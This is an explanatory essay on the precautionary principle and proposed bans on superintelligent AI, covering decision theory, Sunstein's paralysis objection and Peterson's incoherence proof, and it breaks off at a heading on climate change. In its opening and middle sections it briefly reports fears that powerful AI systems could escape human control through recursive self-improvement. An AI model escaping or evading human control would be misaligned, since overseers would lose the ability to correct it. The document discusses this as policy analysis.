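# The Precautionary Principle and Bans on Superintelligence

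## The precautionary principle and the proposals to ban superintelligence

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for action against a possible harm before science has established it. The rules differ on how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what governments must do. Environmental lawyers and diplomats developed the principle from the 1970s onwards. It is now also used in arguments about artificial intelligence, because legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects their bills with a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

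The dispute took its present form in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a short text calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, criticized it as a plain call for the precautionary principle. Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when inventors need no prior approval. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he describes precaution as the "mother, may I" approach to policy. An older criticism underlies his. This is the paralysis objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pressed in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), that strong precaution forbids every option because each carries some risk. If that is right, it forbids the ban too. Defenders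 answer that precaution is coherent when limited to catastrophic and irreversible harm. Which side is right about a particular ban depends on which version of the principle is behind it, and on whether the ban needs the principle at all.

### What superintelligence means and how near it is

Superintelligence is an AI system that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition closely follows the preamble of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which says that many leading AI companies aim to build such systems in the coming decade. A program that beats every living chess player but can do nothing else does not qualify. The bills use their own definitions, which are sometimes broader, and a broad definition can cover systems already on sale. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026)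 makes this objection to the American bill, arguing that AI already in use has, by the sponsors' own account, the traits they want to outlaw.

Critics call superintelligence speculative for two reasons. First, nobody can study the dangers of a system that does not exist, so every account of them extrapolates from weaker systems. Second, critics question the people making the predictions. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes technology "prophets" who promote a narrative that godlike AI is inevitable and claim that only they can keep humanity safe from it.

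Events have since weakened the charge. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two days later Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, called the proof the clearest sign of what is coming and judged that researchers have probably already passed the hardest step towards machines that outthink people. Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep improving themselves without human input. By 1 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers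 Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026).

Wang and Amodei both lead organisations that build these systems, so O'Sullivan's suspicion applies to their forecasts, but not to the proof. Proving a mathematical result falls well short of outperforming humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and there is no agreement that any existing system is superintelligent. Still, a legislator in December 2026 can no longer assume that superintelligence is distant. The precautionary principle mainly concerns a separate uncertainty, whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

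### The parts of a precautionary principle

No official definition settles what the precautionary principle requires. The OECD cites academic work that found at least 19 definitions. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that they have a common structure, which *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets out and tests. Each version has a harm condition (Manson calls it the "damage condition"), which specifies the feared effect; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much evidence must connect the activity with that effect; and a remedy, which may be anything from research on alternatives to a complete halt. Changing any of these parts produces a different version of the principle.

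Manson used this structure to build a version he called the catastrophe principle. Its harm condition is catastrophe and its knowledge condition is bare possibility, so the remedy follows whenever an activity could conceivably end in catastrophe. He rejected the principle with an argument borrowed from the debate over Pascal's wager. Pascal held that the mere possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. His critics replied that God might instead punish people who believe out of prudence, so mere possibility is an equally good reason not to believe. Similarly, any precaution might lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the principle would also count against taking it. A ban on superintelligence that rested on possibility alone would be open to the same objection, because a critic would only have to imagine a disaster that superintelligence would have averted.

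Turner and Hartzell show that requiring some actual evidence, the obvious repair to the precautionary principle, creates a new problem. Nobody has a clear answer to how much evidence should be enough, and the more the principle requires, the less it applies where evidence is scarce, which is the situation that made people want it in the first place. They also find the remedy unclear, because a "precautionary measure" can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its extent, or arranging in advance to repair it. A ban requires abstaining, so an argument that some precaution is due is not enough to justify one.

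### From Vorsorge to Wingspread

Precaution became a broad doctrine of environmental policy in West Germany in the 1970s, as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle. *The precautionary principle: a legal and policy history* (Jordan and O'Riordan, 2004) traces it to the belief that governments should anticipate environmental dangers and, where possible, prevent them. In the 1980s the federal government used it to justify vigorous policies against acid rain, global warming and pollution of the North Sea. The principle required almost no knowledge of a risk. On one account, *Vorsorge* applied when nobody could yet identify a risk, "or even in the absence of risk". The doctrine remained workable because its remedy was to use the best available technology to cut pollution at its source. Officials also tended to couple it with proportionality, which took economic cost and technical feasibility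 into account.

The principle apparently gained its first international recognition in 1982, in the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature*. Sunstein quotes the Charter's best-known words, that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". These words close a clause about activities "likely to pose a significant risk to nature", and without that limit they would stop almost any new technology. Proponents of those activities must also show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Under the neighbouring clauses, people should avoid activities that are likely to cause irreversible damage, while activities that merely may disturb nature need an assessment and careful planning. The Charter is therefore a poorer example of strong precaution than the quoted words suggest.

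Over the following decade, the evidence required for precautionary action shifted back and forth. In 1987, the states around the North Sea agreed that they might have to control dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990, they committed to act even where there was "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) was milder. It covers only "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and in such cases states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

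Rio thus restricts only the excuses people may give for not taking precautions. Turner and Hartzell, following earlier critics, observe that someone who carries on a risky activity without precautions still complies, provided they do not give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

A meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, produced a much more demanding text in January 1998. The convener's account, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), lists 32 participants, among them scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists. They dropped the words "serious or irreversible", so that any threat of harm to human health or the environment is enough to trigger the principle. They replaced the ban on using scientific uncertainty as an excuse with a duty to take precautionary measures even if "some cause and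 effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They placed the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity, though, as Sunstein remarks, everything depends on what the proponent has to show. The statement does not specify a remedy, but it does require an open and democratic process and an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action", which people quote less often.

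The European Union wrote the principle into its founding treaties in 1993 without defining it. The European Commission issued guidance in February 2000, after disputes with the United States over hormone-treated beef and genetically modified food. Under that guidance, officials must evaluate the science, find it insufficient or inconclusive, and examine costs and benefits before they act. Their measures must be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones, and should not aim for zero risk. The measures last as long as the data remain inadequate and the risk remains too high to impose on society. Such a restriction is temporary, at least on paper, which makes it a forerunner of the conditional prohibition, a ban that ends when stated conditions are met.

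Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, has few objections to the Rio or Commission versions. He calls the weak versions sensible, even truistic, and useful against people who demand certainty before they will act. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He assumes that even the strong version requires a minimal degree of scientific plausibility, since nobody thinks that one person's alarm is enough.

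### Stewart's four versions

The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted the positions between the weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle into four groups in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002).

- Non-preclusion: a lack of scientific certainty does not bar regulators from acting against a risk of substantial harm. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is an example.
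- Margin of safety: regulators set limits below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects. The US Clean Air Act, for instance, requires air quality standards that allow "an adequate margin of safety".
- Best available technology: people whose activity has an uncertain potential for substantial harm must use the best available technology, unless they show that the activity presents no appreciable risk. West German policy on acid rain came close to this.
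- Prohibitory: regulators ban such an activity outright, with the same exception. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, put a rule of this kind to a US Senate subcommittee in 2002, in testimony on human cloning and genetic modification. He wanted decisions that would prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

The step from margin of safety to best available technology is the important one because it shifts the burden of proof to the proponent. Stewart rejects the strong versions of the principle as conceptually unsound and expects them to reduce social welfare, since he thinks uncertainty alone does not justify precaution. But he thinks regulators should consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of gaining more information before a risky activity goes ahead. Both considerations can favour delay.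 Someone who agrees with Stewart could therefore support a pause on a dangerous technology because of its option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, without accepting any strong precautionary principle.

Sunstein adds that regulators can match the remedy to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. On that scale, a ban needs stronger evidence than a reporting rule, even when the feared harm is the same.

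### Expected value, deep uncertainty and maximin

Some philosophers treat the principle as a rule of rational choice for situations where people lack the information that ordinary decision theory requires. The ordinary method is to maximise expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability (EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …). This method suits what decision theorists call risk, where the probabilities are known. Under deep uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but cannot give them reliable probabilities. Under ignorance, the worst case, they cannot even list all the outcomes.

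Maximin, the leading rule for decisions under deep uncertainty, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities. Options A and B in the table below come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Option C is the same as B except that its bad outcome is a catastrophe.

| Option | Value in scenario 1 | Value in scenario 2 |
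|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 |
| B | 15 | 5 |
| C | 15 | −1,000 |

Maximin favours A over B because A's worst outcome is 6 and B's is 5. This looks overcautious. If scenario 1 has a probability of 99 per cent, A has an expected value of 6.99 and B has 14.90, and B's expected value is higher whenever the probability of scenario 1 is above one in nine. It makes little sense to give up so much to avoid a slightly worse bad case, so defenders of maximin restrict it to special conditions.

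The choice between A and C is different. If the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent, C has an expected value of 4.85, which is lower than A's. If the probability is 0.5 per cent, C has an expected value of 9.93, which is higher than A's. The comparison of expected values therefore depends on a difference in probability that nobody could measure for an event without precedent, whereas maximin selects A in both cases. This makes maximin appealing here, but it loses that appeal if A might also end in catastrophe, and critics of a ban will argue that it might.

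Cautious rules can also conflict with one another. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail, but it will do some harm to the animals that drink there. Under maximin, one leaves the lake alone, because the worst result of adding iron is a dead lake and harmed animals. Under minimax regret, one chooses the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best available choice in the worst case, so one adds the iron. Supporters of minimax regret prefer it because it gives weight to forgone benefits. Hansson replies that precaution is about avoiding the worst case. The same disagreement applies to superintelligence, because a ban would forgo whatever good such a system might do.

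### The proposals

The texts that would restrict or ban advanced AI differ in their harm conditions, their knowledge conditions and their remedies:

- A Hawaii bill would write precaution into state law on AI.
- The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban that stays in place until there is agreement on safety and public support.
- A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, would establish an international ban on the strength of a forecast.
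- A British bill of 2026, from the MP Alex Sobel, would restrict the steps that lead to superintelligence; Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports the government's view that it is not the right approach.
- An American bill of 2026, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place.

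## Arsenic rules and modified crops: Sunstein's argument that strong precaution forbids everything

Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance at all. He made the argument in a few pages in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), then developed it in a long law review article in 2003 and a book, *Laws of Fear*, in 2005. He is also partly convinced by the simplest objection to the principle, that it costs too much, since a government that paid to remove every improbable danger would soon run out of money. He finds that objection incomplete because poverty is a danger too, so a truly precautionary government would also have to guard against spending too much.

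The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The strong version forbids any act that creates a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, provided that the risk has some minimal scientific plausibility.
2. Regulating an activity creates such a risk, and so does leaving it alone.
3. The strong version therefore forbids both regulating the activity and leaving it alone.

The first premise treats regulation as an act like any other. One might object that the harm from a dangerous activity counts for more than the side effects of restricting it, because governments have a stricter duty not to cause harm than to prevent it. The philosopher Daniel Steel rejects this objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Regulation is a government action, so the stricter duty applies to the harm it causes, while the case for regulating rests on the weaker duty to prevent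 harm. If anything, the distinction favours leaving the activity alone.

The second premise is empirical, and Sunstein supports it with examples of risk trade-offs, in which reducing one risk raises another. A regulation can deprive people of something that would have saved them, or push them towards a more dangerous substitute. It can also cost so much that people become poorer and therefore less healthy.

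### Arsenic in drinking water

The Clinton administration wanted to lower the American limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The proposal became one of the most controversial environmental questions of George W. Bush's first year as president. Experts disagreed about how dangerous arsenic is at such low levels. Sunstein estimated that the stricter limit might save between five and 112 lives a year and would cost more than $200 million a year, or between $1.8 million and $40 million per life saved. Under the strong version of the principle, the limit must come down despite the cost and the uncertainty, because arsenic at 50 parts per billion might kill people and nobody can show that it does not.

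The stricter limit might also kill people. In 2001 Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, said that arsenic occurs naturally in parts of the West and Midwest at 700 parts per billion or more. She said the cost of removing it had forced some water companies to close, and their customers had dug wells and drunk worse water than the companies had supplied.

The expense itself may be harmful, because richer people tend to be healthier. Researchers have variously estimated that regulation causes one death for every $7.25 million, $15 million or $50 million it costs. At those rates, a $200 million rule would cause about 28, 13 or 4 deaths a year. Subtracting these deaths from the lives the rule would save gives a result between a net gain of 108 lives a year and a net loss of 23. Sunstein does not endorse any of the three estimates, and his argument depends only on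 such deaths being possible, which the economists he cites, Paul Portney and Robert Stavins, accept even though they consider them unlikely.

The scientific assumptions behind such estimates also raise this difficulty. When the agency lacks better data, it assumes that the danger of a toxic substance falls in proportion to the dose and that no dose is safe. But some evidence suggests that many substances that are harmful at high doses are beneficial at low ones, an effect toxicologists call hormesis. If that is true of a given substance, a seemingly cautious rule that removes the last traces of it will make people less healthy. Sunstein takes no position on how common hormesis is. He asks which assumption a precautionary regulator should make, and the precautionary principle does not settle that question.

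A regulator can still choose between these possibilities by asking how likely each one is. The strong version of the principle does not allow this, because a minimal degree of plausibility is enough to trigger it and the dangers on both sides are plausible. But the trade-offs also depend on how officials write the rule. If a government paid for water treatment wherever the cost would otherwise close the local supplier, most of the danger from private wells would disappear. Sunstein's examples show that regulation often creates risks, but they don't show that every possible regulation creates a risk as serious as the one it removes.

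### Modified crops and delayed medicines

The main danger of regulating genetically modified food is that people could miss out on its benefits. Opponents of modified crops fear serious ecological damage and large risks to health, though nobody knows those risks precisely. Supporters expect cheaper and healthier food, such as "golden rice", which might greatly benefit people in developing countries. If they are right, a ban could cause many deaths, with a small probability of a great many more. Sunstein argues only that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both the crops and the ban, not that the benefits of the crops outweigh the risks.

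Medicines raise the same problem. Lengthy testing protects patients from unsafe drugs, but it also delays good drugs for people who need them, which economists call the drug lag. It is therefore hard to say whether a precautionary government should require more testing or less.

A defender might answer that a missed benefit is not a harm, so only the modified crops and the untested drugs trigger the principle. This would protect the strong version against many of Sunstein's examples, but the distinction seems arbitrary when a patient dies waiting for a drug. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) examines a proposal by Kramer and colleagues to count forgone opportunities as harms, and warns that the implications could be devastating. Almost every restriction would then trigger the principle, because almost all of them forgo some opportunity.

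Sunstein gives cases in which precaution harms the poor and vulnerable people that some of its defenders value it for protecting. European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in some imported African food, were expected to prevent one death a year in the European Union, where 33,000 people die annually of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the Union by 64 per cent. A ban on the pesticide DDT makes sense in rich countries, but in some poor ones DDT is the cheapest and most effective protection against malaria. Sunstein also thinks the poor would gain most from modified crops, though he acknowledges that this view is optimistic and open to dispute.

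Sunstein concludes that societies have to be selective about precaution, because it is logically impossible to be highly precautionary about everything. Neither Europe nor the United States is more precautionary overall. Europe has been stricter about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and in blood donations.

### Why the principle seems to work

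Many people nevertheless believe that the principle tells them what to do. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice only some of the risks, and he names five psychological mechanisms that determine which ones.

- Loss aversion: people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. In experiments, people who had received coffee mugs, chocolate bars or binoculars valued them far more than people who had not. Similarly, the harm that a new technology might do attracts more attention than the good that a restriction would prevent. People also worry more about unfamiliar risks than about familiar ones of the same size.
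- Belief in a benign nature: people tend to assume that danger comes from human interference. Most think that natural chemicals are safer than synthetic ones, but 85 per cent of the toxicologists in one survey rejected that as a general rule.
- Availability: people judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples. They rush to buy insurance after an earthquake and buy less of it as the memory fades. Heat waves attract little concern, although one killed more than 500 people in Chicago in 1995.
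- Probability neglect: people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, many people took precautions out of proportion to the danger. Some of these, such as extra driving, probably made them less safe.
- System neglect: people look at one problem at a time and miss the wider effects of solving it. Sunstein thinks this is one reason why experts and the public disagree about risk, since experts are more likely to consider the benefits of an activity along with its harms.

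These mechanisms explain why someone might overlook the risks of a precaution, but they do not show that the precaution is wrong, since a person can support a good policy for bad reasons. Sunstein also admits that other biases work against precaution. Officials may ignore long-term dangers, people are often unrealistically optimistic, and some treat a risk as negligible because thinking about it makes them anxious. With superintelligence, availability would lead people to underrate the danger, because nobody can remember a human extinction, while loss aversion would lead them to underrate the technology's potential benefits.

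Sunstein does not deny that people may reasonably pay extra to avoid disaster. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, even though the expected loss from the gamble is $19.80. This preference gives a government some reason to insure against catastrophe, but the strong version of the principle still forbids every option when each carries its own danger. Sunstein advises weighing all the risks, and he later proposed separate principles for catastrophes.

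### Peterson's proof

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that, unlike Sunstein's argument, does not depend on facts about particular regulations. It purports to show that the precautionary principle, as a rule for choosing between acts, contradicts other requirements of rational choice. The proof uses no exact probabilities, but it assumes that one can compare outcomes by how good and how likely they are, and that some outcomes are bad enough to count as "fatal".

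Under the rule in Peterson's first theorem, people should prefer the act that is less likely to be fatal and be indifferent between acts that are equally likely to be fatal. Rush Stewart, a philosopher at the University of Rochester (not the legal scholar Richard Stewart), shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) that this rule conflicts with the simple requirement that, other things being equal, an act is better if a bad outcome is less likely. Suppose that two medicines each kill one patient in ten. Medicine A cures six in ten and leaves three unchanged, while medicine B cures three and leaves six unchanged. The rule requires indifference between them, but A is plainly better.

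A defender can avoid this by dropping the demand for indifference, so Peterson's second theorem does without it. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out its four axioms:

- Precaution: if one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
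- The Archimedean condition: if an act becomes less likely to bring the better of two non-fatal outcomes and more likely to bring the worse one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- Total order: a person can rank all the available acts, and the ranking never runs in a circle.

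Precaution conflicts with the Archimedean condition. An example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel illustrates this, with probabilities added for clarity. The columns give the value of each outcome, with −10 for the fatal one.

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under act 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Probability under act 2 | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Act 2 offers a smaller chance of the best outcome in exchange for a smaller chance of the fatal one. Both acts have an expected value of zero, so the exchange is fair, and a person who accepts fair exchanges should be indifferent between the acts. But the precaution axiom requires that person to prefer act 2 because act 1 is more likely to be fatal, and they cannot consistently be indifferent and prefer act 2.

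Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof's logic but rejects the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for it. Peterson himself describes the intuition behind precaution as the thought that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. Anyone who shares this intuition will deny that a better chance of an ordinary benefit can make up for a higher risk of a fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem adds that it may be unfair to weigh an economic gain in one place against deaths in another, so a theory of rational choice should not assume that all outcomes are comparable.

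Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintained his conclusion. He conceded that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle", but suggested that he could extend the theorem to outcomes that cannot be compared. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, doubted that this extension was possible and thought Peterson's concession decisive, because someone who believes in precaution contradicts only an axiom she never accepted. On his reading, the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis.

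Rush Stewart has since carried out the extension. His proof does not require people to rank every act or to compare the likelihood of every event. In place of the Archimedean condition, he assumes only that, for at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, a person may choose the one that is significantly more likely to end in catastrophe. A defender of Peterson's precaution axiom must deny that any such pair exists. That is implausible if the catastrophe is one person's death, since patients reasonably choose riskier operations with better prospects, but it is easier to believe if the catastrophe is human extinction.

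Boyer-Kassem also criticises the precaution axiom, which compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a nuclear power station is leaking and a team can attempt one of two repairs. Repair Y kills the team in a single scenario with a probability of 20 per cent. Repair X kills them in eight other scenarios with a probability of about 6 per cent each, or 48 per cent in total. Repair X is much more dangerous, but the axiom favours it because 6 is less than 20. Peterson replied that it would be better to describe the eight scenarios as one. Boyer-Kassem wants a general rule for when to merge scenarios, and points out that the eight might involve quite different accidents. The problem matters for extinction because it could come about in many ways that are each unlikely, and a sensible precautionary rule has to add up their probabilities.

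Boyer-Kassem and Peterson also disagreed about cases in which nobody can list the possible outcomes, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to damage the ozone layer. Boyer-Kassem argued that people need the principle most in these cases, and that the theorem does not cover them. Peterson answered that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that the outcomes have a ranking that more information could reveal. Boyer-Kassem accepted this for likelihoods but not for values.

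Even Peterson would keep the principle as a rule about what to believe. Under his proposal, as *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* describes it, policymakers would prefer false alarms to missed dangers and consider every expert view. Such a rule might lead a legislator to believe on fairly weak evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, but it would not determine whether to ban it.

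Rush Stewart explores keeping precaution as a rule for action by weighing trade-offs first and applying caution afterwards. The first step keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. The second uses a cautious rule to choose among them. In the earlier choice between the safe option A and option C, which risked a catastrophe, A had the higher expected value under one estimate of the risk and C under another. If both estimates are reasonable, both options pass the first step and the cautious rule then selects A. A ban on superintelligence could be chosen in the same way if it had the highest expected value under at least one reasonable estimate.

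### Steel's consistency test

Steel takes the paralysis objection seriously and finds the usual answers inadequate. One answer is to ignore any risk that falls below a threshold of evidence, but contradictions remain whenever a precaution's side effects are above the threshold too. Another answer, from the philosopher Per Sandin, is to judge a precaution only against the danger that prompted it. On this view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, whether or not the prescription helps spread resistant bacteria. Steel objects that nothing justifies ignoring a plausible and serious harm, and that doing so would confirm Sunstein's diagnosis of tunnel vision.

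Steel's own solution is to fix the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy in advance, and then apply the same version of the principle to the precaution itself. If that version recommends against the precaution, it cannot be used to justify it. Steel calls this requirement consistency. He adds a second requirement, efficiency, which says that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Together they make up his account of proportionality, the requirement that a precaution fit the plausibility and severity of the threat.

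Under one version that Steel favours, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe. Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes how Steel applies the consistency test to climate change. Steel considers the potential effects of warming catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, and he finds little basis for thinking that this would cause economic catastrophe. This version therefore supports the tax rather than forbidding it. The tax still has costs, as one would expect from Sunstein's second premise, but they are too small to trigger the principle.

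The same version would not apply to arsenic, because a hundred deaths a year in a country the size of the United States are serious but not a catastrophe in Steel's sense. A regulator would have to choose between the old limit and the new one on other grounds, or use a version with a lower harm condition and risk paralysis again.

Manson, who had earlier analysed the principle into its three parts, objects that Steel leaves "catastrophe" unclear. A carbon tax and a warmer climate are easy to classify, but Steel gives no method for classifying harder cases or for comparing a health catastrophe with an economic one. This is a weakness because someone who wants a particular result could define catastrophe to include the harms of the activity and exclude those of the ban.

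Steel argues for leaning towards precaution because governments have often responded to environmental dangers too late, with serious consequences, and have rarely rushed into seriously harmful regulation. Boyer-Kassem replies in his *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that this record supports precaution only against health and environmental catastrophes, while Steel applies the principle more widely. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could count extinction as a health catastrophe, but the record is weaker evidence for stopping a technology in advance, because it concerns pollutants and products that people were already using.

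Consistency removes the contradiction that Sunstein complains of, but it doesn't show that a precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Efficiency doesn't show this either, because it only ranks precautions against one another.

### A ban on superintelligence

The paralysis objection succeeds against the strong version of the principle, as Sunstein defines it, when a government considers banning the development of superintelligence. The government must stop superintelligence because it might kill people, but it must not impose a ban because that might deprive people of treatments that would have saved them. Rush Stewart uses a similar dilemma to illustrate how hard it is to predict a policy's effects. In his example, slowing AI research might help prevent human extinction, or it might delay large improvements in the lives of millions.

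Supporters of the ban could rely on a narrower version of the principle. Its harm condition is human extinction, its knowledge condition is a scientifically plausible mechanism, and its remedy is prohibition. Assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence meets both conditions. Sunstein's first premise is false of this version, which permits risky acts that have no plausible route to extinction. To use his argument against it, a critic would have to show that the ban could also plausibly lead to extinction.

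Slower medical progress would not cause extinction. A ban could plausibly produce the drug lag on a larger scale, but however many people died for want of new treatments, humanity would survive and could lift the ban later. The second premise therefore fails here, but only because the harm condition is extinction. If the condition were catastrophe in Steel's sense, the premise could hold, since delayed treatments might also severely harm many millions of people. Supporters who replace "extinction" with "catastrophe" to make the ban easier to justify therefore also strengthen this objection to it.

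The powers needed to enforce a ban pose more varied dangers. Inspectors would need access to data centres, which a government could abuse to spy on its citizens or favour certain companies. Such abuses could be grave without threatening the species. But if one state threatened to destroy the data centres of a nuclear-armed state, the ban itself might plausibly lead to catastrophe, perhaps even extinction. Steel uses pre-emptive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as an example of an action that precaution cannot justify if every version of the precautionary principle that supports it also counts against it. This reasoning would rule out military enforcement of the ban, but might still allow inspections and trade restrictions.

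A ban could also push development elsewhere, much as the cost of treating arsenic pushed people towards private wells. If one country stopped and a less careful one continued, the ban would risk the same outcome it was meant to prevent, through the same mechanism. No choice of harm or knowledge condition could then separate the risk of the ban from the risk of development, and the second premise would hold. This objection is much stronger against a ban in a single country than against one that all the leading developers observe.

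The hardest case is the loss of help against other dangers. A superintelligent system might stop an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, so the possible harm of the ban is also extinction. For the ban to cause extinction, such a pandemic would have to occur, people with weaker AI would have to fail to stop it, and a superintelligent system would have to be both able and willing to stop it. The bare possibility of this cannot settle the matter, for the reason Manson gave against his catastrophe principle. Requiring a plausible mechanism helps only if the rescue story is clearly less plausible than the disaster story, and a critic can fairly point out that both involve several uncertain steps. If both meet the requirement, the second premise is true and the narrow version forbids the ban along with the technology. Supporters of the ban would then have to argue that it makes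 extinction less likely, which requires comparing the risks on both sides, as Sunstein recommends. They could make that argument without the precautionary principle.

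## Climate change: principles limited to catastrophic and irreversible harm

Climate change was a better test case for defenders of precaution than arsenic or modified crops. Its worst effects could be catastrophic and last for centuries, scientists cannot give them reliable probabilities, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner and Sunstein himself each used it to develop narrower principles that cover only harm of this kind. Both wanted to justify caution even when nobody can say how likely the disaster is. If such a principle supports a ban on superintelligence, the ban's supporters do not first have to show how likely disaster is.

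### Gardiner's core principle

Gardiner starts from a simple choice, quoted in Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects the second option because its worst outcome, a slap, is better than a bullet. Someone who knew the chance of the bullet was one in ten million might still reasonably take the first option. But taking that option looks foolhardy for someone who has no idea of the chance and does not much need the extra $50.

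Gardiner took his conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would occupy in it. He argued that they would use maximin, but he called it an unusual rule and thought it reasonable only in situations with three features:

- The probability condition: the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
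- The gains condition: the chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The outcomes condition: the options that maximin rejects have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Under Gardiner's core precautionary principle, people who face such a situation should take precautions against the worst case. He also requires the outcomes under consideration to be realistic, which excludes the invented disasters that made Manson's catastrophe principle fail. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already roughly judged its probability, which the probability condition seems to rule out. Gardiner presumably means that people can sometimes recognise that one outcome has a negligible probability without being able to measure the probabilities of the others. The philosopher David Resnik separates plausibility from probability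 more sharply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his account, a threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as an analogy or a precedent, and people may accept it as plausible while thinking it almost impossible.

The gains condition lets the principle avoid the paralysis objection in most cases. If a government's action would deprive people of clean water or cheap food, the condition is not met, so the principle does not require the action.

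Gardiner claimed that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases of precaution, and he placed it midway on a scale from weak to strong. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes both claims, using precautions from navigation that do not fit on a single scale. A captain in fog, for example, might slow down, post a lookout or steer further from the coast, and it would be odd to call one of these a stronger form of another. The objection does not count against using maximin in the situations Rawls described. But it is a reason to doubt that a ban is simply the strongest form of a precaution whose weaker forms include testing and licensing, since each works differently and can fail differently.

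### Climate change as the test

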